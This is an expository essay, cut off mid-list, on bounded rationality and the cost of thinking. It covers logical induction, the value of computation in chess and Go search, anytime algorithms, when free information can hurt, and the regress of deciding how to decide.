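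Suppose one-tenth of the digits in a long stretch of pi are 7s, and a forecaster must give a probability that each digit is a 7. The Brier score, a common way to score such forecasts, is the squared distance between the forecast and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. Forecasting 0.1 every time gives an average score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Forecasting 0.5 gives 0.25, and forecasting 0.91 gives about 0.75.

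MacFie uses scores like this to compare methods, and then weighs accuracy against the computation required. The simplest way is to set a limit on computation and look for the most accurate method within it. It matters that these scores are averages. If we judged methods by their worst case, the best forecast would be 0.5 for every question that the method couldn't solve exactly. A forecast of 0.5 never scores worse than 0.25, whereas a forecast of 0.1 scores 0.81 whenever the digit is a 7.

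Averages depend on the class, however, and a question can belong to many classes. Someone who knows only that the digit is odd should presumably give 7 a probability of 0.2, since there are five odd digits. MacFie accepts that the choice of class is somewhat subjective. This is hardly a problem for digits of pi, but it isn't obvious which other questions belong in the same class as a famous conjecture.

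### Credences that change through thinking

The statistician I. J. Good recognized the conflict between probability theory and limited reasoning by 1950, well before Savage's paper. He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that can change through thinking alone, without any new evidence. Andrew Critch, one of Garrabrant and colleagues, illustrated the idea in a 2016 talk with three claims and the credence a reasoner might have in each:

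| Claim | After one minute | After one day | With unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ten-sided die lands on 7 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, given a snapshot | 10% | 15% | 16% |
| The tenth digit of √10 is 7 | 10% | 1% | 0% |

Thinking doesn't help the reasoner judge the first claim. It helps somewhat with the second, because the reasoner can work out more of what the snapshot implies, and it settles the third.

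Numbers like those in the last row cannot obey the usual probability axioms at every moment. Arithmetic implies either that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7 or that it isn't. An agent that is certain of arithmetic must therefore always give the claim the same probability, either 1 or 0. So if an agent's credence in a mathematical claim moves from 10% to 0% through thought, the agent was breaking the axioms at 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same point using implication. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, since every statement implies every mathematical truth. A claim must be at least as probable as any claim that implies it, so a perfectly coherent reasoner would have to be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

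Good proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners, but a reasoner also needs to know how to update its probabilities. In an example MacFie quotes, the logician Kurt Gödel considered the claim that, for every n, at least one digit between the nth and the n²th digits of pi is not 0. Gödel said that the probability of this claim approaches 1 as one checks it for larger and larger n. The philosopher George Boolos asked for what n the probability would exceed 0.999, but nobody had a rule that would answer him.

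### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, gives a partial answer. It relaxes the Dutch book argument by limiting how clever the bookmaker can be. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a market that runs day after day.

On each day n, the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. The price is the reasoner's credence that φ is true. At that price, the reasoner will buy or sell a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. A trader is a rule that takes each day's prices and returns orders to buy and sell.

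We value a trader's holdings on day n under every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that is consistent, by the rules of "and", "or" and "not", with what the theorem prover has proved by then. The trader *exploits* the market if, over time, these possible values have a lower bound but no upper bound, so that it can make unlimited gains at limited risk. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

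The bookmaker who took 0.90 from the sensible contestant is now a threat only if an efficient procedure can find the digits. If prices forever ignored a pattern that such a procedure could find, some trader would grow rich.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can produce prices like this for any theorem prover. Their construction, given in the longer paper, relies on the fact that for any single trader there are prices at which that trader won't trade. The algorithm combines the traders into one "supertrader", includes more of them each day, and sets prices at which the supertrader won't trade.

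Suppose the price of "this digit is a 7" stayed at 5 cents for an endless series of remote, random-looking digits, one-tenth of which were 7s. A trader could keep buying, waiting for old shares to pay before buying many more, and make an average of 5 cents a share. If the price stayed at 20 cents, another trader could profit by selling. So the price has to approach 10 cents. It will stay close to 10 cents as long as no efficient trader can pick out places where 7s are more or less common than one in ten.

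Garrabrant and colleagues state the result on the assumption that late digits of pi are hard to predict. A trader has enough time by day n to compute the nth digit, so the example also needs digits much further out, such as digit number 2ⁿ on day n.

Similar arguments show that prices settle down in the long run, because a trader could otherwise profit by repeatedly buying low and selling high. In the limit, prices also obey the laws of probability. More surprisingly, a sentence's price can be close to $1 before the sentence is proved. If an efficient procedure produces a list of sentences that are all theorems, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the theorem prover will take far longer to reach it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proving them.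 After Hardy had checked enough of them, he had good reason to believe the next one before he could prove it.

The method also handles undecidable classes, Hacking's third kind of case. Given an efficiently produced list of programs that never stop and any computable limit on the number of steps, the probability it assigns to a program stopping within the limit approaches zero along the list. This holds even if nobody can prove that the programs run forever.

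The theory also restricts how a dynamic probability can be expected to move. A logical inductor's price today equals, on average, its expectation of its later price, with an error that vanishes over time. The contestant's credence of 0.1 in a digit fits this pattern, because doing the computation would have a one-in-ten chance of raising it to 1 and a nine-in-ten chance of lowering it to 0, and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. A contestant who expected more thought to raise the credence on balance should raise it now.

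In the limit, a logical inductor gives probability 1 only to sentences that the theorem prover can prove. So if Gödel's claim about pi is true but has no proof in the system, its probability will stay below some number less than 1 in the long run, however many digits anyone checks. This drawback comes from using a computable method, since Garrabrant and colleagues note that no such method can both be coherent in the limit and become certain of every universal claim whose instances are all true.

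These results don't give the contestant a number to use today. The guarantees concern the limit, or what happens as n grows, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe the known bounds on the speed of convergence as poor. In their longer paper, they also show that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, because a trader can gain only a limited amount in that time. For example, a reasoner could price every digit at 90 cents for the first million days and still be a logical inductor.

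The theory isn't a method of decision either. Of the seventeen requirements for good reasoning that Garrabrant and colleagues collect, their algorithm meets the first twelve. It fails to run efficiently, and it fails to direct its effort toward the claims that a decision depends on. They trace the last of these requirements to Savage's 1967 paper, so the algorithm leaves his original request for a theory that counts the cost of thinking unmet. (A later theory, of bounded rational inductive agents, applies a similar test to choices.)

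### Is logical omniscience a harmless idealization?

One could reply that Savage's problem was never serious, because decision theorists may study agents that do mathematics without effort, just as physicists study frictionless planes. On this view, the contestant falls short of an ideal, as everyone does, but that is not a flaw in the ideal.

Declan Smithies argues in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (2015) that rationality requires logical omniscience, and that our ordinary judgments about who is rational, properly understood, support this requirement. He holds that logical facts themselves justify belief in logical truths, whether or not a person can see them. By that standard, the contestant has justification for being certain of the right digit but can't use it. The position is consistent, but it doesn't help the contestant choose a digit.

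Richard Pettigrew, in *Logical Ignorance and Logical Learning* (2021), offers a compromise that builds on Hacking's idea. He describes what credences a logically ignorant person may have at a given time, how the person should revise them after learning a logical fact, and when such ignorance is irrational. He still requires ideal agents, which have no limits on computation or storage, to be logically omniscient. Mattias Skipper and Jens Christian Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for Non-Ideal Agents* (2020), object that many earlier proposals either replace logical omniscience with another logical idealization or give up on logical competence altogether. Their own theory ties an agent's credences to what the agent can infer with its limited resources. This seems the right place to look for a way to repair Hacking's axioms, which don't distinguish an agent that hasn't bothered to draw an obvious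 conclusion from one that couldn't have drawn it.

Whether the idealization is harmless depends on what we use it for. In the omelet case, a minute's arithmetic gives the cook the ideal agent's choice, so ignoring that minute does little damage. The comparison with friction suits such cases, because a little more thought brings the cook closer to the ideal agent, just as a little less friction brings a real object closer to the frictionless model. The comparison doesn't suit the bet on pi. A contestant who has done nine-tenths of the computation will usually be no closer to knowing the digit than one who hasn't started, and the gap between a credence of 0.1 and the ideal agent's credence of 1 is large. The same problem arises in public-key encryption. The private key follows mathematically from the public one, so an agent that satisfied the axioms could read everybody's messages, and a theory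 that gave agents this power couldn't explain why people use encryption.

The idealized agent also never has to decide what to think about next, as every real reasoner must, because it already knows every consequence of its beliefs. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, observes that many things follow from any piece of information and that logic alone doesn't determine which are worth inferring. A waiter with three dishes for three people learns who ordered two of them and concludes that the third person ordered the last dish. Countless other conclusions are equally valid, but this one gets the food to the right person. Icard quotes Alan Turing's remark that such choices separate "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", not a sound reasoner from a fallacious one. He proposes to judge an inference like any other act, by how much it helps the agent reach its goals. Without knowing the digit,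 the contestant can tell that computing it fails this test, because the computation would raise the expected prize by 90 but cost 500.

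## A chess move against the clock: when to stop thinking and act

The contestant in the pi game had only one computation to consider, and its possible gain was far too small to justify doing it. A chess player can choose among thousands of small computations on every move, and each one uses time on the clock. The player therefore has to decide what to think about as well as when to stop.

Both chess players see the whole board, and chance plays no part in the game. By an argument that goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1913, every position has a correct value, which someone with unlimited time could find by working backward from the end of the game. A win for White counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A position has the value of the highest-valued position White can move to if it is White's turn, or the lowest-valued position Black can move to if it is Black's. This method,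 known as minimax, gives every position a value of 1, ½ or 0.

Nobody can apply minimax from the opening through to the end of every possible game, because there are something like 10¹²⁰ of them. Computers have worked out the values of positions with up to seven pieces, but a game starts with thirty-two. So people and programs look a limited number of moves ahead, estimate the value of each position where they stop, and apply minimax to the estimates. Suppose White is choosing between moves A and B, and Black has two sensible replies to each.

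| White's move | Estimate after Black's first reply | Estimate after Black's second reply | Current estimate of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The last column gives the lower figure in each row, since Black will choose the reply that is worse for White. The correct value of a position is always 1, ½ or 0, so none of these figures can be correct values. They are averages over what White thinks the correct value might be, like the contestant's credence of 0.1 in each digit, and they also allow for mistakes if the opponent is fallible. White should now play A, unless more thought would be worth the time.

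### The price of a thought

In 1968, I. J. Good proposed that a chess program should choose what to search by the expected benefit of each step. He later distinguished two standards of rationality. Type I is ordinary maximization of expected utility, which ignores the resources used in thinking. Type II, in the definition Russell and Subramanian quote, is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

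On their reading, a type II player with a time limit runs whichever search picks the best move, of those that finish in time. Taken literally, this is nearly as demanding as choosing by actual value, because the player can't know which search that is before running them. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald made the idea more usable in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop, and in their version the agent judges a computation by what it can expect from it beforehand.

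Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, explain how it works. At any moment the agent has a current estimate of each action, and the action with the highest estimate is its default. It can take the default action immediately or do a computation first. Russell and Wefald treat the computation as an act like any other. It changes nothing on the board, but it uses up time and may change the default. The agent follows a two-step procedure:

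1. Keep doing the computation with the highest expected net value, until none has a positive net value.
2. Take the action that now has the highest estimate.

The net value in the first step is the value of computation. For a computation c, we can write it as

VOC(c) = E[maxₐ Vₜ₊₁(a)] − maxₐ Vₜ(a) − cost(c)

Here Vₜ(a) is the current estimate of action a, and Vₜ₊₁(a) is its estimate after the computation c. The agent doesn't know the result of c in advance, so E averages over the possible results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. The first term is how good the agent expects its best option to look after computing, and the second is how good its best option looks now. The difference between them is the gain, from which we subtract the cost.

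Suppose White could spend a minute looking more deeply at Black's first reply to B. White expects this to change the estimate of B to either 0.70 or 0.40, with equal probability.

| Result of the search | Probability | Estimate of A | Estimate of B | Move chosen | Its estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is better than it looked | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | B | 0.70 |
| B is worse than it looked | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | A | 0.60 |

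After the search, White's chosen move will have an average estimate of 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.65. Without the search it is 0.60, so the gain is 0.05. White should search if using the minute reduces the value of White's position by less than 0.05, and otherwise play A immediately.

Half the time, White will still play A after the search. The whole gain comes from the other half, because a computation is useful only if it might change what the agent does. Spending a minute on Black's second reply to B, which White estimates at 0.80, would be useless. Whatever the search found, Black could still choose the first reply and hold B to at most 0.55, so White would still play A. Russell (2013; first published 1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, calls such positions irrelevant and gives tests that let a program skip them.

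The value of a computation in this sense is different from the information it provides. Suppose White puts a third move, C, at 0.20, and a minute's search would revise that to 0.05 or 0.35 with equal chance. Like the search on B, this search has two equally likely results, so each provides exactly one bit of information. But the search on C gains nothing, since even 0.35 is well below A's 0.60. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that an agent that always does the most informative computation may get only an arbitrarily small fraction of the available gain.

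Whether an action is worth thinking about also depends on the other options. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014; first published 2012) gives an example with three actions. The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the agent knows the value of the third. The agent can find out exactly what either of the first two is worth, but doing so reduces its utility by 0.2. If the third is worth 0, the agent should check the first, because it would choose the second over the third even if the second were worth only 0.25. If the third is worth 1, checking the second becomes more valuable than checking the first, because the agent can switch to the third if the second turns out to be worth 0.25. So no score that rates each action by itself can always identify the right one to think about.

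The formula also needs the loss from time spent thinking, measured in winning chances, but a chess clock shows only the time. Russell and Wefald assume that the utility lost by doing a computation depends only on how long it takes. This is reasonable in chess, where the position doesn't change while the player thinks, but less so for a driver about to miss a turn. When a player has a fixed total time for the game, the loss from using a minute now is whatever that minute would have gained on a later move.

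Hay and colleagues applied this idea to Go. Their program chose moves by simulating many games from the current position. It stopped when the estimated benefit of another simulation fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, with a basic allowance of 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against a standard version of the same program. The standard version selected simulations by a rule designed for playing slot machines, where every bad pull loses money. But simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so that rule leads the program to simulate unpromising moves too rarely. It also doesn't determine when to stop. Saving simulations helped most with middling allowances, because stopping early led to bad moves when the allowance was very small, and the saved simulations added little when it was very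 large.

### Two searches that are worthless separately

The example of moves A and B assumed that White would search once and then move. But a computation may also be valuable because it makes another worth doing, which may in turn justify a third, and so on. Tuisov notes that calculating this full value is usually as hard as solving the original problem. Russell and Wefald instead evaluated each computation as though it would be the last, which makes its value easy to calculate but sometimes badly wrong.

 

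Suppose that White has two small searches available instead of the one big one. Each will move the estimate of B up or down by 0.04, with equal chance. One search can take B to 0.59 at most, which is still below A's 0.60, so it can't change White's move and its gain is zero. The same is true of the other search. An agent that evaluates one step at a time therefore plays A immediately, however cheap the searches are. Doing both leads to these results:

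| Results of the two searches | Probability | Estimate of B | Move chosen | Its estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both up | 0.25 | 0.63 | B | 0.63 |
| One up, one down | 0.50 | 0.55 | A | 0.60 |
| Both down | 0.25 | 0.47 | A | 0.60 |

The average in the last column is 0.6075, so the two searches together gain 0.0075. If White had to commit to both, they would be worthwhile if each took time worth less than 0.00375. But White can stop after a disappointing first search, since B can't then overtake A. White therefore needs the second search only half the time and makes 1.5 searches on average, so the plan is worthwhile if each search takes time worth less than 0.005.

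Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule recommends a computation, the best possible policy also continues. The rule can still stop too early, as it does here. Stopping is guaranteed to be best if the rule would recommend it now and in every situation that further computation could lead to. White's position does not meet this condition, because after one good result B would stand at 0.59 and the second search would by itself gain 0.015.

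Russell and Wefald (1989) called the one-step assumption "untenable in general" in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, but they still used it in an Othello program. The program soundly beat a standard search that evaluated positions the same way. Russell later refined it to examine one move at a time, and the new version won six of eight games against a standard program that looked six moves ahead. Eight games aren't many, but the new version examined only about 76,000 positions, compared with 4.6 million for the standard program. A rule that stops too early can evidently still do well if it spends its time on the right positions.

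Hay and colleagues offer a compromise called the blinkered policy, which considers any number of further computations as long as they all concern the same action. Both of White's small searches concern B, so this policy would find their joint value. In tests with 25 options, it did significantly better than all the other methods they tried. The one-step rule soon got stuck at a point where no single computation could change the choice.

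On average, a sensible agent loses no more utility by deliberating than it could gain from a better decision. Hay and colleagues show that the expected number of computations can't be more than the gain from perfect information divided by the utility lost per computation. Suppose that move A wins half of all simulated games, and that move B wins either one-third or two-thirds of them, with equal chance. Learning which is true would raise the chance of winning by 1/12 on average, so if each simulation lowers utility by 0.001, the best policy runs an average of at most 83 simulations.

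But a particular run can go on for much longer. A simulated win for B and a simulated loss cancel out as evidence, so whenever wins and losses are level, the agent knows exactly as much about B as when it began. If the first simulation was worth running, the next one is then worth running too, however many the agent has already run. The agent is certain to stop eventually, but there is no upper limit on how many simulations it might need.

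### When free information can hurt

With no cost to subtract, it seems that more thought could never be a bad idea. In 1967 Good proved something close to this for evidence. Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, sets out the theorem and questions one of its assumptions. Suppose an agent can learn, for free, which of several mutually exclusive propositions E is true. Then

Σ_E p(E) · maxₐ EU(a | E) ≥ maxₐ EU(a)

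The left side is the expected utility of learning first and then choosing, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. In Neth's example, two horses are equally likely to win a race. A bet on either pays $1 if the horse wins and loses $2 otherwise, so without more information the best choice is not to bet. But the first horse has a 3/4 chance of winning in rain, the second has a 3/4 chance in sunshine, and an accurate weather forecast is available for free. Someone who hears the forecast first can bet on the horse more likely to win in that weather, with an expected profit of 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $2 = $0.25.

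The proof starts from the fact that, after learning something, the agent can still do whatever it would have done before. If it always did so, its expected utility would be the same as if it had learned nothing. Changing its choice when the news favors another action can only raise that expected utility. The agent may be unlucky and learn something misleading, but it can't expect in advance to be worse off.

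To apply this argument to thinking, we have to treat the result of a search as an observation. For a bounded agent, the argument then works only if the agent's current and later estimates meet certain conditions. First, the current estimate must equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates the agent might have later. Logical inductors approach this condition in the long run. White's estimate of B meets it, since 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.55.

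This isn't enough. Suppose B is a flashy sacrifice, and White knows from experience that a minute spent looking at sacrifices produces either excitement or gloom, regardless of their merits. The estimate will still go to 0.70 or 0.40 with equal chance, and the average is still 0.55. But before searching, White expects B to be worth 0.55 in both cases. Searching would lead White to play B half the time, losing 0.05 compared with A, so the free search has an expected value of −0.025, whereas the formula for the value of computation gives +0.05. An agent therefore also needs to trust its later estimates, which means it must now expect B to be worth 0.70 in the cases where it will later rate B at 0.70.

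Good guarantees this trust by assuming the agent is certain it will update by conditionalization, which means that when it learns E, it adopts the credences it already had on the supposition that E is true. Neth argues that a rational agent shouldn't be certain of this, because how someone will respond to evidence is an empirical matter, and strokes, drugs and well-documented fallacies can all interfere. An agent that gave such failures zero probability could never come to suspect them, whatever it learned about itself.

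In Neth's main example, Ann knows that a fair coin will be tossed twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or she can decline. Declining is best, since either bet has an expected value of −$0.50. Before she decides, she can see the first toss for free. But she thinks there is a small probability ε that she would then commit the gambler's fallacy, in which case seeing heads would make her 90% sure of tails next, and seeing tails would make her 90% sure of heads. The bet would then seem to be worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and she would take it. Looking therefore has an expected value of −ε/2 dollars, so Ann does better not to look.

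Ann could safely look if she could bind herself to ignore what she sees. But she is predicting what she will actually do, and she thinks she might not ignore it. Neth compares her to Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Ann need not be irrational, since she may go on to conditionalize perfectly. She avoids the information only because she isn't sure that she will. People do similar things for good reasons, as when a teacher marks essays without looking at the students' names.

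The case against looking is easy here because the first toss can't help Ann. In a second example, the coin has an unknown bias, so either result on the first toss makes the same result 2/3 likely on the second. Ann can make a small bet that wins or loses $1, or a large one that wins $2 or loses $10. If she responds correctly to the first toss, she takes the small bet and expects to make about $0.33. If she overreacts enough to take the large bet, its expected value by her current estimate is −$2. She should therefore look unless the chance of overreacting is more than one in seven. So Neth's argument refutes the rule that free information is always worth having, but it doesn't justify avoiding useful information because of slight self-doubt. For bounded agents, the doubt is often more than slight, because a half-finished search can mislead them in ways they can partly foresee.

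### Algorithms that can stop at any time

Even an agent that knows exactly when to stop thinking needs a result to act on. The computation of the digit of pi gives no usable result until it finishes. MYCIN, a medical program that advised on infections, had a similar limitation. Schut and Wooldridge explain that when identifying an infection took 48 hours, MYCIN could not reach a decision sooner, though doctors often have to begin treatment based on early signs.

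Chess programs make sure they have a move ready when time runs out by searching one move deep, then two, then three, and keeping the best move from the deepest search they have finished. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy called such methods *anytime algorithms* in 1988. An agent can interrupt an anytime algorithm at any point and get an answer, resume it with almost no overhead, and expect the answer to improve with time in a regular way. A *performance profile* records the expected quality of the answer after each amount of time. Engineers can compile it from past runs, so the agent doesn't have to work it out while the clock is running.

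Profiles make it possible to divide time between problems. Suppose an agent must answer one question in three minutes and another in five, with these gains from successive minutes of thought:

| Question | First minute | Second minute | Third minute | Fourth minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Due in three minutes | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Due in five minutes | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Boddy and Dean's method works backward from the last deadline. The final two minutes can only go to the second question, where they gain 0.08 and 0.06. Each of the first three minutes then goes to the question with the larger next gain. These minutes add 0.10 from the first question, 0.05 from the second and 0.04 from the first, bringing the total to 0.33. An agent that worked forward, always taking the largest gain available, would spend only one minute on the first question before its deadline and gain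 0.31 in total.

Boddy and Dean proved that their method is optimal when each additional minute on a question gains no more than the minute before. White's two small searches break this condition, because the first gains nothing and the second gains 0.0075. A method that chooses each step by its immediate gain will never start on a question where insight comes suddenly after a long stretch of apparently useless work.

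Eric Horvitz developed similar ideas for medical decisions. His 1987 paper *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* separates the value of the decision itself from the drawbacks of the reasoning behind it, such as delay or a recommendation that the doctor can't follow. When delay does enough harm, a rough method has a higher expected value than a complete analysis, even though its answer is worse.

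Recent work applies the same idea to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. *The Evolution of Thought* (2025) identifies a "Reasoning Completion Point", after which longer reasoning brings little or no benefit, so even a small penalty for time or computation is a reason to stop. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026), training made models' reasoning much shorter without reducing their accuracy. Dividing computation between questions seems to be harder, and *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) concludes that reasoning models fail to do it. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tests agents that explicitly reason about which work to do next. They did better than matched agents without this step on four benchmarks, with three leading models. They also used more of their allowance, so some of the improvement may come from stopping later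 rather than from choosing better work.

### Decision trees that grow

Chess suits all these methods because its rules fix every possible continuation in advance. The economist Peter Hammond considers decisions without this advantage in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (2026). He begins with an agent that draws a tree of its possible choices and their consequences but has to cut it short. At each cut, the agent assigns a number for how good it expects the rest to be, much as a chess program evaluates the positions where its search stops. It then maximizes expected utility over the shortened tree as if those numbers were final outcomes.

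Hammond calls a tree *enlivened* if it can also grow branches that the agent could not have listed beforehand. Suppose an agency deciding whether to deepen a village well compares the costs of drilling and a stronger pump with the benefits of more water. During the analysis, somebody realizes that the deeper well could lower the water table under neighboring villages. The agency now has a new option, commissioning a groundwater survey before it decides, and new consequences to consider if it doesn't.

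For such cases Hammond proposes a repeating procedure. After each decision, the agent discards the branches that are no longer possible, enriches what is left of the tree, and makes the next decision by expected utility on the new tree. Enriching the tree is the difficult step. Discarding branches frees time and attention for parts of the tree the agent had left out. A skilled chess player does something similar before a single move, picking out the continuations most likely to occur or to change the result and looking at those more closely. Hammond suggests that Simon's satisficing makes more sense for enriching the model than for choosing actions, since an agent can reasonably stop enriching when the model seems good enough.

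Other economists have studied agents that are unaware of some possibilities, but they usually assume a complete list that the theorist can see even if the agent can't. Hammond doesn't assume such a list, which is more realistic but makes the value of computation harder to apply. White could say that a search would revise B to 0.70 or 0.40, but the agency couldn't have given a probability to discovering the problem with the neighboring villages before anyone had thought of them.

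The agency can still expect some kind of surprise and allow for it in the numbers at the cuts, for instance by giving a higher value to plans that are easy to reverse. Hammond thinks an agent should make these numbers as reliable as its evidence and resources allow. A chess program can check its evaluations against millions of finished games. An agency that digs one well has much less evidence to check its numbers against, so its choice may depend heavily on a number it can hardly test.

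## An agent that pays for each thought: deciding how to decide

An agent uses time when it works out whether more thinking is worthwhile. Icard ran a simulation to test whether the benefit of this extra step could outweigh the time it takes.

His agents act in a small artificial world with five linked variables. They observe some of the variables and must choose an action without knowing the rest. They think by drawing samples, each of which is a complete way the world might be, and they draw likelier ones more often. An agent then takes the action with the highest total utility across its samples. Each decision has its own utilities, between 0 and 100, and its own penalty per sample, which averages 1.5.

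Seven agents drew the same number of samples every time. The eighth, the metareasoner, looked at the price first and used this rule:

| Price of one sample | Samples drawn |
|---|---|
| Above 2.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 2 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 9 |
| Below 0.5 | 15 |

Icard charged the metareasoner the price of one extra sample for applying the rule. These are the averages over 100,000 runs, after subtracting everything the agents paid:

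| Agent | Average utility |
|---|---|
| Always 1 sample | 65.6 |
| Always 2 samples | 67.4 |
| Always 3 samples | 67.4 |
| Always 4 samples | 66.8 |
| Always 5 samples | 65.9 |
| Always 7 samples | 63.5 |
| Always 9 samples | 61.1 |
| Metareasoner | 68.5 |

Nine samples may be well worth taking if each lowers the score by 0.3, but nine is far too many if each lowers it by 3, so an agent that always takes the same number has to compromise. The metareasoner doesn't, and it beat the best of the others by 1.1. When Icard let it apply the rule without any deduction, it averaged 70.6. It would therefore have stayed slightly ahead even with a deduction of 3 each time it applied the rule, twice the average deduction for a sample.

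Icard chose the rule, knowing what range of penalties for thinking to expect. He penalized the agent for applying the rule but not for finding it. An agent that had to find its own rule would also have to decide how long to look for one, and how long to spend on that decision.

### An endless series of decisions

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage wrote that it would be more realistic to treat calculation as an act that a person must decide on, but he suspected that any formal attempt to do so would lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

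In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) illustrates the regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. Working out the amount takes effort, so the person also has to decide how to work it out. That decision takes effort too, which creates a third decision, and so on. The reason for adding the second decision is equally a reason for adding the third, so there is no obvious place to stop.

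Hacking's reply to Savage also dealt with the regress. He held that we can ignore the time and effort that go into the last decision about how to think. In an example that Icard quotes, a programmer spends ten minutes with a pencil choosing a rough simulation over an exact solution that would take the computer far longer. The ten minutes hardly matter, so the advice is sensible for the programmer, but a chess player can't ignore twenty minutes spent choosing which line to analyze.

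The economist John Conlisk sets the problem out in symbols. Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, calls the original decision problem P and writes F(P) for the same problem with the cost of thinking included. Suppose X(T) is the decision an agent reaches after an amount of effort T, and each unit of effort costs C. If Π is the payoff, F(P) is the problem of choosing T to maximize

E[Π(X(T))] − C · T

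If the agent puts in no effort, it uses a rule of thumb. As its effort T increases, its decision tends to get closer to the perfect one, with some random variation. But solving F(P) also takes effort, which the formula leaves out. Including that effort gives a third problem, F(F(P)), and so on.

In 1964 William Baumol and Richard Quandt called choosing the best amount of effort in F(P) "optimal imperfection". Conlisk asks why an agent that can't solve P should be able to solve F(P), which is often more complicated. The agent might learn the right amount of effort from experience, but he thinks the conditions for this are delicate. It has to meet a series of problems that stay hard enough to take substantial thought, yet all call for the same amount of effort.

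Conlisk doubts that the series of problems usually converges. He still advises economists to stop at F(P), because people do face the question of how much effort to put into a decision, while F(F(P)) seems "overly convoluted". He admits that assuming agents solve F(P) perfectly may be only a convenient compromise. That seems reasonable for an economist who needs a usable model, but it doesn't explain why a rational agent may stop there.

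Thorstad considers another way to stop, proposed by the philosopher Jon Elster. At some level, the agent satisfices, which means it takes an action that is good enough. But people often deliberate about where to set the standard for "good enough", so the standard raises the same question as Icard's rule.

### Does the series ever settle down?

In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress against the view that an action is intelligent only if intelligent planning comes before it. The planning would need earlier planning, and so on forever, which he thought made the view absurd. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, answers that an infinite series isn't absurd in itself. Game theorists often assume, without harm, that all the players know the rules, know that the others know them, and so on without end. Mongin thinks a regress of decisions is harmless if it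 converges, meaning that beyond some level, adding another level no longer changes the decision.

He and Bernard Walliser published a formal analysis of the regress in 1988, and his later paper simplifies it. A firm has to decide how much to produce, and the best amount depends on the wage. It pays programmers that same wage to work out the amount. Suppose, for illustration, that the full rule for the best amount is "make 100 units if the wage is low and 60 if it is high".

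Mongin assumes that a rule costs more to implement if it includes more distinct decisions. The firm therefore does better with "always make 100" when the wage is low and with "always make 60" when it is high. But a rule for choosing between those two also includes two distinct decisions, so a simpler rule does better at the next level up. This repeats at every level, so the series never converges unless the best output is the same at every wage.

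Mongin concludes that optimizing can be irrational, because applying the principle of optimizing to its own use gives a different answer from applying it only to the outside world. A cruder routine, such as optimizing up to some level and then keeping the result, avoids this problem but may be very inefficient. He claims only that this argument puts the burden of proof on defenders of optimization, not that it proves them wrong.

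The example doesn't seem damaging. When the wage is low and all one-decision rules cost the same, the firm makes 100 units at every level, and only the rule behind that choice keeps changing. Also, to replace the full rule with "always make 100", someone has to know that 100 is the right amount at the current wage, which is what the firm was paying the programmers to find out. Mongin's stronger, general point is that under other assumptions about costs, accounting for the cost of calculation can change the output too, and nothing guarantees that the changes will stop.

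Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that the regress can end. In his example, an agent can take either $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can read the number but doesn't know whether it is prime. It could try to compute the answer, or, if it doesn't know how hard that would be, it could first buy a book of algorithms.

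Lipman builds up a list of the agent's options in stages:

1. Start with the ordinary actions, such as taking the $100.
2. Add every procedure the agent could use to reduce its uncertainty about the options already on the list.
3. Include any new uncertainty that those procedures bring, for instance about how much they cost.
4. Go back to step 2.

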